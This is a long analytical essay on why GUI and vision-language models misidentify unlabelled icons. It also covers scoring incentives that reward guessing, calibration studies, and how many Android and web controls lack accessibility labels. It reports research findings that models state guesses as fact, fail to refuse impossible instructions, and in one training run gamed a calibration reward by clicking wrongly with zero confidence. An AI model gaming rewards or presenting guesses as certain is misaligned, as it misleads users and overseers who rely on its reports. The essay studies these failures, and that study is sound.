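People can sometimes tell what an unlabelled control does because designers rely on conventions, such as a house or a magnifying glass. tempertemper's accessibility blog post *What I wish was in WCAG* (2022) quotes Tori Clark, who talked on a podcast about using speech-recognition software. She could "pretty reliably" activate a house icon by saying "home".

But conventions vary between countries. The post gives the example of the tick, which many apps use for "done" but has traditionally marked wrong answers in Sweden and often marks them in Finland. It also argues that designers run out of familiar pictures as they add functions to an app, so they turn to more obscure ones.

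The familiar functions seem to cover only a small part of what icons do. Haque and Csallner took 21,314 icons from mobile apps and picked one human-written caption at random for each. The three most common captions covered only 8% of the icons, and 43% of the icons had a caption that no other icon shared. These figures exaggerate the variety, since "go back" and "return to previous page" count as different captions. Even so, a model that could recognize only a few dozen standard icons would probably have to guess at many of the others.

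Relying on a strong convention still produces some errors. If a model were right about 95% of familiar icons, it would misdescribe an average of one icon on a screen with 20 of them. That error would be hard for the model to detect, because the icon would look just like the ones it usually describes correctly.

### How people manage

Sighted people use apps with unlabelled icons every day, but they have more to go on than a model that sees only one screenshot. They remember what a button did last time, hover over it to see a tooltip, or press it and undo the result. An agent could likewise learn what a button does from the screen that follows a click.

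People can't always tell what a control does from its appearance, either. With speech-recognition software, users press a button by saying its accessible name, which they may not be able to see. A post at tempertemper gives a first-hand account of guessing wrong twice and then having to display a number over every control. Clark said she had tried "remove", "cancel", "delete" and "trash" for bin icons in different places.

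Her experience shows that a picture doesn't determine a control's name. It doesn't show that a picture fails to determine the function, because she may have known what those buttons did. Still, "cancel" and "delete" can mean different things, and a model that sees the bin icon has to choose between them.

### What models know about widgets

A stronger objection is that models already know what most controls do. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first version October 2025) concludes that current models are "generally aware of the functions of individual widgets". The benchmark has 3,483 questions about 292 applications on six platforms. For questions about a widget's function, the screenshot marks the control and the model chooses from a list of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.4%, o3 and GPT-5-Chat both 84.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 81.5%.

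These scores are higher than those in *AutoGUI-v2*, which deliberately selected controls with lookalikes. They are good evidence against the idea that models have learned little about icons. But a list of four options rules out most functions in advance, and a blind user who asks what a control does doesn't provide such a list.

Shi and colleagues removed the answer options from their questions about interfaces, which cover layout and system states as well as widget functions. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 52.0–55.5% for GPT-5-Chat and from 85.2% to 55.1–57.2% for o3, depending on which model judged the answers. The team thinks the models' underlying knowledge is the same but harder to recall and express without options.

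Some of the drop may also come from the questions themselves. One of the team's examples asks which of several statements is correct, which makes no sense without the statements. The team also doesn't report a separate free-form score for widget functions. The multiple-choice scores probably still overstate how often models can name a function unaided, but the size of the drop may not accurately measure by how much.

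The benchmark also provides little evidence about functions that a screenshot doesn't reveal, because the instructions for generating questions made "unknown" or "none of the other options are correct" the right answer when the screenshot didn't show enough to determine the answer. A high score therefore means that a model usually recognises what the screen shows, which is consistent with some functions remaining hidden.

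Models were less accurate at predicting what an action would do. In these questions, the screenshot shows where the action takes place, and the model chooses the resulting screen from several candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.8%, compared with 81.5% for widget functions. GPT-5-Chat scored 71.6% and o3 74.8%. Part of the difference comes from harder options, because the wrong candidates include similar screens from the same session. But a model can evidently identify what a control is for without being able to predict exactly what will happen next.

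Models also misjudged system states. On one Safari screen, o3, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged that a "What's New" panel was blocking the icons behind it, but the icons still worked. Even if the models had recognised every icon, they would have been wrong about what clicking the icons did.

Newer models have since replaced the commercial models tested in both benchmarks and would probably do better. But later tests don't necessarily measure the same skill. The August 2026 test by Jahin and Parvez, for example, concerns where a control is rather than what it does.

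Shi and colleagues also argue that a model must have this kind of knowledge to complete tasks. They turned 39 of their questions into practical tasks and tested five models on both versions. No model completed a task after answering the matching question wrongly. This is only weak support for their argument, because the models rarely succeeded even after answering correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 20%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded.

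One of their cases is more persuasive. The small agent model UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed to add a note to a presentation in 32 attempts. It kept inserting comments or text boxes, apparently because it hadn't learned that the "View" button led to the notes pane. Once the researchers told it how to open the pane, it completed the task.

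## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

Controls on identical-looking screens can do different things, so some wrong answers are unavoidable. This ambiguity doesn't explain why a model states a guess as fact instead of abstaining (declining to name a function or saying that it is unknown).

There are four main candidate causes. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed part of a model's training or input and measured the result. The rest is inference from how models are built or how they compare with each other.

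| Proposed cause | Shown by intervention | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Learned associations outweigh the image | Training on answers that mention visible details raises scores | That associations produce confident false functions |
| Small icons lose detail when encoded | Shrinking the screenshot lowers scores | That lost icon detail, rather than blurred text, is responsible |
| Models wrote the training descriptions | Nothing in the studies below | That trained models pick up both the errors and the certain tone |
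| Scoring gives no credit for abstaining | Rewarding accurate confidence comes with less overconfident clicks | That the same would hold for naming functions |

### Learned associations

A vision-language model's language component usually learns from a vast amount of text before it handles any images. In *VGA*, Meng and colleagues argue that it keeps following patterns from that text even when the image doesn't support them. They showed several models a screen with a blue "Start" button for drawing and asked how to draw a picture. LLaVA, the model they built on, suggested using a drawing app on a phone or tablet. Similarly, a model trained on data that nearly always links bins with deletion may answer "delete" whatever else the screen shows.

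The team tested its idea by changing the training data. Most of its training answers mention an element's shape, colour or position. A model trained on them scored 90.8 on the team's test, while one trained without these references scored 48.3, below LLaVA's 53.5. The test had only 44 questions, and its grader, ChatGPT, may give higher scores to answers that mention colours and positions. Merging the two training stages also lowered the score to 62.4, so scores depend on more than attention to the image. The team did not measure how confident the wrong answers were.

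Jandial, Li and colleagues varied the description of a control while keeping the screen the same (*Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Findings of EACL 2026). Their benchmark has 100 Windows screens, with about 17 descriptions of one control on each. One description might name an icon, while another might say which two controls it sits between. The agent model UGround-V1-7B missed the target for 22.6% of these descriptions. It missed only 1.3% when the team added synonyms, paraphrases or spelling mistakes to the clearest descriptions.

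A model that has learned to connect common names with familiar icons would probably show that gap. But the harder descriptions also require spatial reasoning, which many models do badly, so weak spatial reasoning may also contribute to the gap. A more direct test would replace only the bin icon with another and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Detail lost in small icons

A small icon covers only a few of the patches that a vision encoder processes. When Meng and colleagues reduced their model's input to 336 by 336 pixels, its score fell from 90.8 to about 59. Shrinking a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels to fit that square would leave a 72-pixel icon about 10 pixels wide, smaller than one 14-pixel patch. Lower resolution blurs text as well as icons, so icons may account for only part of the drop.

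Zooming in should help if lost detail is the main problem, but it produced mixed results when Tao and colleagues tested it. They had models point once, cropped the screenshot around that point to 80% of its width and height, and had them point again. They report that average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 79.0% for ShowUI-2B and from 77.7% to 79.1% for UGround-V1-2B. The averages before and after cropping appear to weight the six test categories differently, and plain averages of the categories give smaller gains, to 77.5% and 78.0%. On mobile icons, where lost detail should matter a great deal, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9% for ShowUI-2B and from 72.0% to 66.4% for UGround-V1-2B, but rose from 48.5% to 58.5% for the general-purpose Qwen2-VL-7B.

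Jandial and colleagues also cropped their screenshots around the target, and eight of their 12 models then missed it more often. Their explanation is that a closer view doesn't help a model understand how elements relate to each other. But they had chosen large, clearly visible targets because GPT-4.1, which wrote their descriptions, was unreliable on small elements. The crop therefore had little lost detail to restore.

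Lost detail can explain why a model mistakes one icon for another, but it explains less clearly why the model sounds certain. The reason may be that the encoder produces numbers for every patch, however blurred, without any explicit signal that detail is missing. The model would have to learn from examples when those numbers are unreliable.

### Descriptions written by other models

Many of those examples come from other models. Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate their 63,800 training examples, and they acknowledge that the data is noisy. GPT-4 received only the text of each app's element records, not the screenshots, so it had little information about controls whose labels were missing.

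Jandial and colleagues report "a notable number of hallucinations" in such descriptions from GPT-4.1, although they give no rate. To remove these errors, the researchers had the model check whether the visible details were correct, whether words such as "left" and "above" applied strictly, and whether the description fitted only one element. People then reviewed the remaining descriptions.

In a later experiment, the team had GPT-4.1 write descriptions intended to make UGround-V1-7B fail. People judged only 62.0% of the descriptions that caused a failure to be correct, though an extra selection step raised this to 82.1%. These descriptions were deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary training data is probably lower. The errors also concern which element a description refers to. None of the checks involved pressing a control, so a description that gave the wrong function could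 pass all of them.

Training on unchecked descriptions could teach a model to sound certain. If GPT-4.1 guesses that a bin deletes a draft and writes "deletes the draft", nothing in the training data shows that the description was a guess. But neither team compared a model trained on unchecked descriptions with one trained on checked descriptions, so this remains an inference.

Better descriptions might not be enough anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can produce falsehoods even if its training data contains none. Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, it gives:

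rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid

Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are hard to judge. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by two of the same authors, made a similar argument earlier. The function of an odd icon in an obscure app may also follow no pattern, although nearby controls usually offer some clues.

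Kalai and colleagues' proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never say anything false. They therefore need a second argument to explain why later training doesn't teach models to abstain.

### How scoring rewards guesses

Most tests of these models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a model's score, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

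A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is more than zero only if

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If there is no penalty for a wrong answer (*k* = 0), the model should answer however unsure it is. With *k* = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with *k* = 9, only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule, but start from a confidence threshold *t* and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). They list the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.

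The curved arrow from the earlier example illustrates the effect. The table gives the expected score in each case for naming the arrow's most likely function.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Arrow, no name (64% sure) | Arrow and name (70% sure) | Arrow, name and label (98% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 9 | −2.60 | −2.00 | 0.80 |

With a penalty of 9, the model should name the function only when the button has a label.

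Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular language-model tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give some. None of the ten tests interface controls, but interface tests often score answers similarly. VenusBench-GD, for example, rewards refusal only when the requested element is absent, so a model that is unsure which of two visible icons archives a message gets no credit for saying so.

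### What the scoring argument leaves open

The rule assumes that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model with 95% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time will keep guessing even when the penalty is 9.

The argument also explains why models guess more fully than it explains why they state their guesses with certainty. A grader that checks only whether the control's function is correct could give "This probably deletes the draft" full marks, so a model need not lose points by hedging. Multiple-choice tests leave no room for hedging, and some graders may penalize it, but neither fully explains why a model would answer a user's open question without hedging.

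Changing the instructions does not always stop a model from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They would say that training had taught the model to guess, which is plausible but hard to test from outside.

Incentives alone don't explain why similar models behave so differently. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL refused 63.8% of requests for elements that weren't there, compared with 31.6% for the 4-billion version and 25.6% for the 30-billion version.

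### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. A score of 0 means perfect calibration. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that was right half the time and always reported 50% confidence would also score 0.

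Models may become less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, according to Kalai and colleagues. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before this training. The contrast is consistent with their account of scoring, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers.

Models that click on interfaces can be badly overconfident. *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of screenshots from professional software with many small targets. Calibration error was 0.59 for UI-TARS-7B, 0.48 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

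The team then retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a different reward to produce HyperClick, which outputs a confidence score with every click. Training rewarded the model for hitting the target and for giving a confidence score close to a set value, which is 0 for a miss and rises towards 1 at the centre of the target. HyperClick's calibration error was 0.25.

This is the most direct evidence that rewards affect overconfidence, but the new reward may not explain the whole fall in calibration error. Accuracy on the same test also rose, from 26.8% to 48.2%. If the model's confidence had stayed the same, that rise alone would have accounted for about 0.21 of the 0.38 fall. The paper reports no calibration error for a model retrained only to hit the target, a comparison that would have separated the two effects. HyperClick's confidence also isn't quite a probability, because a correct click at the midpoint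 of a target's edge is assigned a value of only about 0.14.

Rewarding a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately can also backfire. When the team rewarded only how well the model's confidence matched its results, the model learned to click in the wrong place and report zero confidence. Its accuracy on an easier test fell to 2.1%. Any scheme that rewards abstention therefore also has to reward correct answers.

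### Uncertainty about location

Tao and colleagues looked for signs of uncertainty in how a model chooses the digits of a screen coordinate. Before choosing each digit, the model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. If 6 scores highest, 5 and 7 should also score fairly well, because they represent nearby positions on the screen. The team expected the scores to form a clear, smooth peak when the model had found its target and a flatter or more irregular pattern when it had not.

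To measure this, it defined a peak sharpness score. With *p* for the digit that has the highest logit and *m* for that logit:

sharpness = 4.5 × *m* × (*p* × |left slope| + (9 − *p*) × |right slope|) / 9

Each slope is the average change in logit per digit on that side of the peak. But an average slope depends only on its two ends, so most of the terms cancel. With *v*₀ and *v*₉ for the logits of the digits 0 and 9, the formula becomes

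sharpness = *m* × (*m* − (*v*₀ + *v*₉) / 2)

The score excludes the digits next to the peak, so it doesn't measure whether the peak is smooth. If the peak is at 0 or 9, a separate formula gives an equally clear answer less than a quarter of the score it would get elsewhere.

Even so, the score was related to accuracy. These are the averages on ScreenSpot, a general test of locating controls:

| Model | Correct | Near miss | Other error |
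|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The team found that sharpness differed significantly, in the statistical sense, between correct answers and other errors, but not between correct answers and near misses. This fits its view that near misses are mostly pointing errors. But the standard deviations are about 0.3, so the groups overlap heavily and no threshold would separate them well. Cropping the screenshot also raised sharpness for wrong answers. UGround's score for errors other than near misses rose from 0.25 to 0.46, so the model became more confident in the errors it still made.

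These scores are weak evidence of whether a model is unsure what a control does. They can peak sharply at the bin icon even when the model is wrong about what the icon does, so a sharp peak is no evidence that it has understood the function. In captioning, the user has already indicated the control, so the model may have no location to be unsure about. Uncertainty about location can reveal uncertainty about function only when the request names a function. If a user asks for the button that archives a draft and the model's scores are split between two icons, the model may be unsure what they do, or it may just be pointing badly.

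Researchers can also look for uncertainty without access to logits by asking a model the same question repeatedly. In *SafeGround*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2026) had six models locate each target ten times and measured how widely the clicks spread. They then tested how well the spread distinguished wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models.

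Wang and colleagues used the spread to decide when a model should hand over to a stronger one. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B alone located 52.4% of targets and Gemini 3 Pro alone located 53.3%. When Holo1.5-7B passed its uncertain cases to Gemini, the pair located 58.7%. The method uses test cases with known answers to set a threshold that will very probably keep the share of errors among accepted clicks below a chosen limit. The limit here was 34%, which is far too high for a payment button. For GTA1-7B, no threshold could meet a limit of 42%, because some of its wrong clicks were as tightly grouped as its right ones.

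A developer could apply the same idea to functions by asking a model ten times what a bin icon does and treating differing answers as a sign of uncertainty. This should catch unstable guesses, but it would miss errors caused by a strong learned association. A model that always connects bins with deletion will answer "delete" all ten times, even in an app where the bin icon archives items.

### Noticing a problem without stopping

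Training a model to click may weaken its ability to refuse. Zhou and colleagues' prompt allowed refusal, yet most of the interface-specialised models never refused correctly, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 78.1% of the impossible requests. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the specialised models adapted too closely to training tasks in which the target nearly always exists. This explanation is an inference from comparing different models. General-purpose models can also fail to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 40.7% of these requests, and 38.9% of the 54 impossible instructions used in *MEGA-GUI*.

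Newer models have higher overall scores on VenusBench-GD. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports 80.1% for its 27-billion-parameter model. But only about 15% of the benchmark's items call for a refusal, so a model could reach that score without refusing at all.

Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tested the same models with and without a prompt to check feasibility. The prompt helped GPT-5 greatly, including with instructions that contradicted themselves, such as clicking "delete" to save a file, where its rate of stopping correctly rose from 4.4% to 50.6%. The interface-specialised UI-Venus-1.5-8B barely improved, from 0.9% to 2.2%.

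The team then used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity. They used pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions to find the pattern of activity that distinguishes a conflict. When that pattern appeared, the software added a second pattern associated with stopping. Steering and the prompt together raised the average rate of stopping correctly across five open models from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on feasible tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%.

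The detection step was essential, because adding the stopping pattern to every request cut Qwen3-VL-8B's success on feasible tasks from 70.8% to 46.2%. The models' internal activity must therefore have contained some information about which requests were faulty, even though the models usually acted on them. For these tasks, at least part of the problem is that the models fail to turn a recognised conflict into a refusal.

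Huang and colleagues tested instructions that either contradict themselves or are not supported by the screen. An unlabelled bin icon that archives drafts is a harder case. It contradicts nothing on the screen, so this kind of steering may have no sign of conflict to detect.

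## How many controls lack a usable label

How often a blind user or an agent has to guess at a control depends on how often developers leave it without a useful label. Software can count missing labels across millions of elements, but a label that is present may still be empty of meaning or false. The bin button that deletes a draft could be in any of four states:

| State | Label on the bin button | What a checker needs to detect it |
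|---|---|---|
| No label | (none) | The accessibility tree |
| Placeholder label | "button" or "image" | The tree and a list of typical filler |
| Wrong label | "Archive" | Knowledge of what the button does |
| Adequate label | "Discard" | Knowledge of what the button does |

Automated checks are reliable only for missing labels, and Google acknowledges this limit in its own scanner. Checking labels against a list of filler words catches many placeholders, but it misses any that aren't on the list and can't distinguish wrong labels from adequate ones.

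Some checks find indirect signs of a bad label. *Accessible or Not* (2022), an audit of Android apps, derives ten types of fault from Google's guidelines, including two elements with the same spoken text. If a screen has two buttons called "Delete", one for the draft and one for an attachment, a checker can flag the pair even though neither label is false. Newer tools, such as *ScreenAudit* (2025), use large language models to look for screen reader errors. A language model might flag the label "Archive" on a bin icon, but the label could be right and the icon badly chosen. If a button archives drafts but has a bin icon and the label "Delete", the error is much harder to catch because the label and icon agree.

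### Content descriptions in two Android collections

In *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) counted content descriptions in Rico and AndroidControl, two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test models. Rico comes from a 2017 crawl of more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, records people carrying out written instructions on a phone, with the accessibility tree and the person's action saved at each step. They analysed half of AndroidControl's published files, covering 7,623 tasks in about 700 apps.

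Most elements on a screen don't need a content description, so the team needed a rule for deciding which ones do. An element counts if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is visible and takes up space on the screen.
2. It is neither a container, which only groups other elements, nor a web page embedded in the app.
3. It shows no text of its own.
4. It is an image, a button or an input, or it responds to a tap or a long press.

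Coverage is then the share of these elements that have a description:

coverage = elements that need a description and have one / elements that need a description

The team also reports coverage for "icon-like" elements, which are tappable images and buttons that show no text. These are the closest match to the unlabelled icon buttons that models misjudge.

| | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
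|---|---|---|
| Screens recorded | 66,261 | 49,822 |
| Elements that need a description | 502,585 | 1,462,544 |
| Coverage, all of these elements | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Coverage, icon-like elements | 33.20% | 62.75% |
| Coverage, buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Coverage, images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Coverage, inputs | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Placeholders, as a share of descriptions | 10.25% | 1.95% |

The paper's total of 17.4 million elements includes everything the software read. The percentages are based only on the roughly two million elements that needed a description, which is still a very large sample.

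Inputs (text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers) had the lowest coverage in both collections. A wrong guess about an input can put data in the wrong place, but the coverage measure exaggerates the problem. Text fields should take their names from hint text or a nearby caption. *Accessible or Not* counts a content description on an editable text field as a fault, so a correctly labelled text field lowers the coverage figure.

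Counting hint text as a name raised input coverage in AndroidControl only from 27.21% to 30.99%. But the team didn't count captions, and Rico doesn't record hints. The rule can also hide missing names, because a nameless text field isn't counted as nameless if a user has already typed something into it.

Placeholders were much rarer than missing descriptions. The team counted a description as a placeholder if it named the type of element ("image", "button"), repeated the developer's internal identifier, or was a single character or a bare number. Treating placeholders as missing lowered coverage only slightly, to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl. For every placeholder in AndroidControl, about 38 elements had no description.

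The placeholder count is approximate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that a keyword list will miss descriptions that read well but are wrong. The identifier test may also wrongly flag some good labels, since a developer who labels a control "Discard" could easily have used `discard` as its identifier too.

### Decorative images and other gaps in the rule

Decorative images, such as ornamental lines and background pictures, need no description, but the accessibility tree doesn't show which images are decorative. The rule therefore counts them as missing a description, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe their coverage figures as lower bounds. People can also find the distinction difficult. Two of the researchers separately classified 300 elements and agreed on the label status of 93.3%. Of their 20 disagreements, 11 were about whether an element without a description needed one.

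This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with icon-like elements, because a graphic that responds to a tap is rarely just decoration. The 62.75% figure is therefore more useful for icon buttons, and it means more than a third of them in AndroidControl had no description.

These figures are lower bounds on how many elements have any description. They don't measure how many have an adequate one, because a button that deletes a draft counts as covered even if its description is "Archive". The rule also leaves out every container, including those that respond to a tap. Some developers build a button by wrapping an icon in such a container. If neither has a description, the rule counts the icon as unlabelled but not the container, which is the element the user operates. If the container has a good description, the rule may still count the icon as unlabelled.

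### Why the difference is not a trend

Coverage was 39.5 percentage points higher in AndroidControl than in Rico. The team repeated the comparison under four variations of its rule, such as leaving out disabled elements, and the difference stayed between 29.6 and 40.2 points. One variation tested whether Rico looked worse because the main method ignored some of Rico's extra information about element types. Using that information narrowed the difference by only 1.6 points.

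The difference is therefore real, but it doesn't show that Android developers have improved. Rico came from a broad crawl of free apps, while AndroidControl covers 833 apps chosen so that people could demonstrate tasks in them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the AndroidControl apps were probably better maintained. The two collections also differ in capture method and Android version.

Rico has about 8 elements per screen that need a description, and AndroidControl has about 29. As a result, an average AndroidControl screen has more elements without a description (12.5, compared with 6.2 in Rico), despite its much higher coverage. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that AndroidControl, the newer collection, has much less "accessibility debt", their term for missing descriptions, but this is true only of the share of elements without a description, not the number per screen.

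Measuring a trend requires following the same apps over time. Fok and colleagues did this in 2022, tracking missing labels across successive versions of Android apps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list their study among several earlier audits. Ross and colleagues had reported widespread missing labels on image buttons, and *Accessible or Not* and another study had each examined more than a thousand apps. By 2020, researchers were already training models to predict missing labels, as in *Unblind Your Apps*.

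Highly rated apps don't have better label coverage than poorly rated ones. In Rico, coverage was 19.38% in apps with an average rating below 3.5 and 17.61% in those rated above 4.5. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that users either don't notice missing descriptions or don't mark apps down for them. Most people who rate apps can probably see the screen and never hear its descriptions. Coverage varied more by category, from 7.78% for weather apps to 28.14% for house and home apps, but most categories were close to the average.

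### Which controls people touch

AndroidControl's recordings also show which controls people used. Each tap is stored only as a pair of coordinates, so the team matched it to the innermost element at that point or, if that element didn't respond to taps, to the nearest surrounding element that did. The team then compared the tapped elements with the other elements on the same screens.

| Elements compared | Touched, with a description | Others, with a description | Difference in points | Part arising within a screen |
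|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that need a description | 54.1% | 56.9% | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| Those that respond to a tap | 55.9% | 52.6% | +3.3 | +2.0 |
| Icon-like | 70.0% | 61.0% | +9.0 | +3.5 |

Icon-like elements that people touched were 9.0 percentage points more likely to have a description than those they didn't touch. About 5.5 points of this gap arose because people tapped more on screens where more of the icons had descriptions. The other 3.5 points arose because, within a given screen, people were more likely to touch the icons that had descriptions.

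The negative difference for all elements is misleading because most of the untouched elements in that comparison were images that don't respond to taps, whereas people mostly touched elements that do. The icon-like comparison avoids this problem, and its result doesn't depend heavily on how the team matched taps to elements. The difference was still 7.4 points when the team kept only taps that landed directly on a tappable element.

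Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that people may choose controls they can identify. But a content description doesn't appear on the screen, so someone working by sight couldn't have used it to choose. A more likely explanation is that developers take more care over common controls such as search and back, which many tasks also require. The data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

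This pattern could inflate benchmark scores if agents do better on controls that have descriptions. For example, an agent that succeeded with 90% of described icons and 60% of the rest would score 81% on icons described as often as the touched ones, and 78% on icons described as often as the untouched ones. These success rates are invented, and the study didn't run any agents. The size of the effect would also depend on whether people ask agents to use the same kinds of controls that appear in the recordings. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that benchmarks report success separately for targets with and without descriptions, which would show how much an agent relies on the descriptions.

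### Labels and the length of a task

The team also checked whether people needed fewer steps when more of the elements on their screens had descriptions. Tasks with above-median coverage took 5.39 steps on average, and those below the median took 5.71. A statistical model then tried to separate the effect of coverage from the number of elements on the screens:

log(expected steps) = β₀ + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × log(number of elements)

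Here exp(β₁) is the factor by which the expected number of steps changes if coverage goes from 0% to 100%. The first version of the model gave 0.82, which would mean 18% fewer steps. But it adjusted for the total number of elements on all the screens the person visited, and that total automatically grows with the number of steps. Adjusting for such a total can create an association between coverage and steps where none exists.

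A better version used only the first screen inside the app, before the length of the task could affect the count. The factor was then 0.986, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.895 to 1.086, so there was no evidence that coverage affects the number of steps.

This result is weak evidence about agents, because the recordings contain only people's actions. People who can see a bin icon get no help from its hidden description, so there was little reason to expect labels to shorten their tasks. An agent that reads the accessibility tree might depend entirely on that description. The number of steps is also a rough measure of difficulty, since a short task can include one control that is very hard to identify.

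### Web home pages

WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, runs the largest regular count of accessibility errors on the web. It used its own testing software, WAVE, to scan the home pages of a million leading websites (WebAIM, 2025), and repeated the scan in February 2026. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detected errors per page, up from 51. Lancaster and Cutmore's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) and Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) relay most of the detailed 2026 results below. The exact share of unlabelled inputs comes from Octahedroid's *How to Tackle Web Accessibility Requirements*.

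| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form inputs per page | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Inputs without a proper label | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Pages with an unlabelled input | 48.2% | 51% |
| Pages with an empty button | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Pages with an empty link | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Errors per page, pages with ARIA | 57 | 59.1 |
| Errors per page, pages without ARIA | 27 | 42 |

Developers labelled a slightly larger share of inputs in 2026, but they also added more inputs, so the average number without a label rose from about 2.2 to 2.3 per page. Since only half of the pages had any unlabelled inputs, those pages averaged about 4.5.

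The web and Android figures for inputs aren't comparable. WebAIM accepts a name from any of four sources (a `label` element, `aria-label`, `aria-labelledby` or `title`), while the Android study counts only content descriptions in its main figure. WebAIM also tests only home pages, so it misses most checkout pages and the forms that appear after a user logs in.

Labels on the web can also be present but useless. In 2025, WebAIM found that 13.4% of images with alternative text had questionable or repetitive text, such as "image", a filename or a copy of the words beside it. One in five images used as links had no alternative text. WebAIM warns that automated tools, including its own, can't detect every failure.

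Pages that use ARIA, the markup that can supply hidden names, had 17 more errors on average in 2026 than pages without it. This difference doesn't show that "wrong ARIA is worse than no ARIA", as Agiledrop concludes, because the pages with ARIA include those that use it correctly. The claim can still be true of a single control, for instance if an `aria-label` replaces a button's correct visible text with something false.

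WebAIM cautioned in 2025 that ARIA had not necessarily introduced the errors, since pages that use it tend to be more complex. The types of error support this caution. Low-contrast text accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on an average page that year, and adding a hidden name to a button doesn't change text colour. The gap between pages with and without ARIA also shrank from 30 errors to 17, mainly because pages without ARIA got worse, in a year when the use of ARIA grew by 27%.

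Some ARIA does cause errors. In 2025, 35% of menus built with ARIA created barriers because they lacked the necessary markup or keyboard behaviour. Researchers would have to compare versions of the same page with and without ARIA to find out how much of the overall gap it causes.

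## What experiments show about labels and model accuracy

More than a third of the icon-like controls in AndroidControl have no description. Measuring how much the missing labels reduce a model's accuracy requires an experiment, but most published experiments change something else along with the labels.

### The ideal test

An ideal test would keep the screen, the task and the model the same and change only the label. The bin button that deletes a draft would appear once with no label, once with the correct label "Discard" and once with the false label "Archive". Repeating this for several hundred controls would give the model's accuracy without labels (*a*₀), with correct labels (*a*₊) and with false ones (*a*₋). Correct labels would raise accuracy by *a*₊ − *a*₀, and false ones would lower it by *a*₀ − *a*₋.

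Real software contains both kinds. If a share *q* of the labels is correct, adding labels raises average accuracy only when

*q* × *a*₊ + (1 − *q*) × *a*₋ > *a*₀

or, rearranged,

*q* > (*a*₀ − *a*₋) / (*a*₊ − *a*₋)

Suppose a model is right about 70% of unlabelled icons, 98% of correctly labelled ones and 30% of falsely labelled ones. With these invented figures, labels would help if more than 59% of them were correct. In the curved arrow example, an ideal model ignored labels too unreliable to be useful. A real model may follow them anyway, which lowers *a*₋ and raises the share of labels that must be correct for them to help.

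The test also has to specify the model's input, since a hidden label can't help a model that sees only the screenshot. It should include captioning too, because a model can often find the control an instruction refers to just by matching the instruction's words to a label.

### Describing each box in words

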